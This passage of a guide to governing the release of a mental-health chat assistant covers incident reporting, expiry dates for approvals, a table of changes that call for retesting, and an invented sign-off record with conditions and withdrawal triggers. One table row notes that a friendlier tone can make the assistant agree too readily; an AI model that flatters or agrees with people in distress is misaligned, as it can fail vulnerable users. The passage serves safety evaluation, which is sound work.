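OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* offers one way to handle such reports. The company published it in September 2026 with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. According to 日本時事新聞, any employee can propose an incident for publication, and the Safety Advisory Group settles disagreements. Letting any employee start the process is useful because the person who notices a failure often doesn't manage the product. The company still has the final say, so customers might also ask their supplier to notify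 them directly.

#### Expiry dates and changes

An approval should have an expiry date even if nothing seems to have changed, because users change how they use a product. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models that fall under the EU's AI Act. OpenAI reassesses its report on each of these models at least every six months and revises the report after further training or riskier integrations, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. An expiry date works best if missing it has a consequence. For example, when the approval for the invented company's assistant expires, the assistant stops accepting new users until someone renews it.

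The company also needs a list of changes that trigger new tests before the expiry date. The list should cover more changes than the law's definition of a substantial modification, since a one-line change to the instructions can affect how the assistant responds to distress.

| Change | Why the old result may not apply | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| Model, including a supplier's update | Any reply may differ, and the grader may be less accurate on the new ones | All late-disclosure scenarios, with a fresh check of the grader by clinicians |
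| Instructions | A friendlier tone can make the assistant agree too readily | Fixed scripts every time; all scenarios if the change affects tone, safety or length |
| Memory | A mistake or warning sign can carry over into later conversations | Linked conversations spread over simulated weeks |
| Tools or filters | The crisis line may appear late or not at all | Tests through the finished app, including one with the filter off |
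| Audience or language | New users may describe distress in ways the scenarios don't include | The hazard log first, then new scenarios written with people from that group |
| Pattern of use | Conversations may be longer than any the team tested | Tests at the new lengths, with updated weights |

Small changes can add up, as they did in GPT-4o. The company should therefore test the combined version before each release and repeat the full test at least every six months, even if no single change seemed to require it.

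### The invented assistant's sign-off record

The chief executive first chose to delay the release. The original test's upper bound of 0.67 percent relied on an assumption about repeated runs, so the company paid clinicians to write 800 more scenarios. It agreed in advance to use the new result, whatever it was, and ran all 1,000 scenarios once each, with memory off.

Turning memory off was a difficult choice because no test had covered weeks of linked conversations, but without memory the assistant can't take account of warning signs from earlier ones. The outside clinician accepted the lack of memory for a limited period because the current version has no memory either, so users would be no worse off.

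Everything in the record is invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Release with conditions, 1 December 2026 |
| Version and setting | Release candidate with its recorded model, instructions, web search and crisis-line filter; memory off; text chat in English; adults |
| Criterion | Fewer than 1% of conversations with a disclosure of suicidal thoughts fail, at 95% confidence |
| Result | No failures in 1,000 scenarios run once each; upper bound about 0.56%, allowing for the grader's mistakes. Criterion met |
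| Open doubts | Real people in crisis may be harder to help than simulated users. The grader's known failures came from an older version. The logs contained only 20 real disclosures. The supplier can update the model at short notice |
| Residual risk | At the limit, one person a month gets a bad response during the first stage, and ten a month after full release. The result could be delayed help, injury or death. The assistant will also miss warning signs from earlier conversations |
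| Accepted by | Chief executive, by name |
| Second approval | Outside clinician, by name, for the first stage only |
| Recorded objection | One adviser with experience of a suicidal crisis thinks the 1% limit is too high for replies that encourage self-harm |
| Response to the objection | A single such reply suspends the release |
| Condition 1 | A random tenth of users get the new version, which should produce about 100 disclosures a month |
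| Condition 2 | Clinicians read every disclosure the software finds, plus 500 other conversations a week; users know about this before they start |
| Condition 3 | Access widens only after 299 reviewed disclosures without a failure and a new approval by both people |
| Condition 4 | Memory stays off until the assistant passes tests of linked conversations over six simulated weeks |
| Condition 5 | The previous version stays ready, and staff can restore it within an hour |
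| Pause and review | Any failure after a real disclosure; a clinician's written concern; a drop of half in the number of disclosures the software finds |
| Withdraw at once | Any reply that encourages self-harm; four failures in a month; a crisis-line filter that stops working |
| Test again before release | Any change to the model, instructions, memory, tools, filters, audience or language |
| Expiry | 1 June 2027; without a renewal, the assistant accepts no new users |
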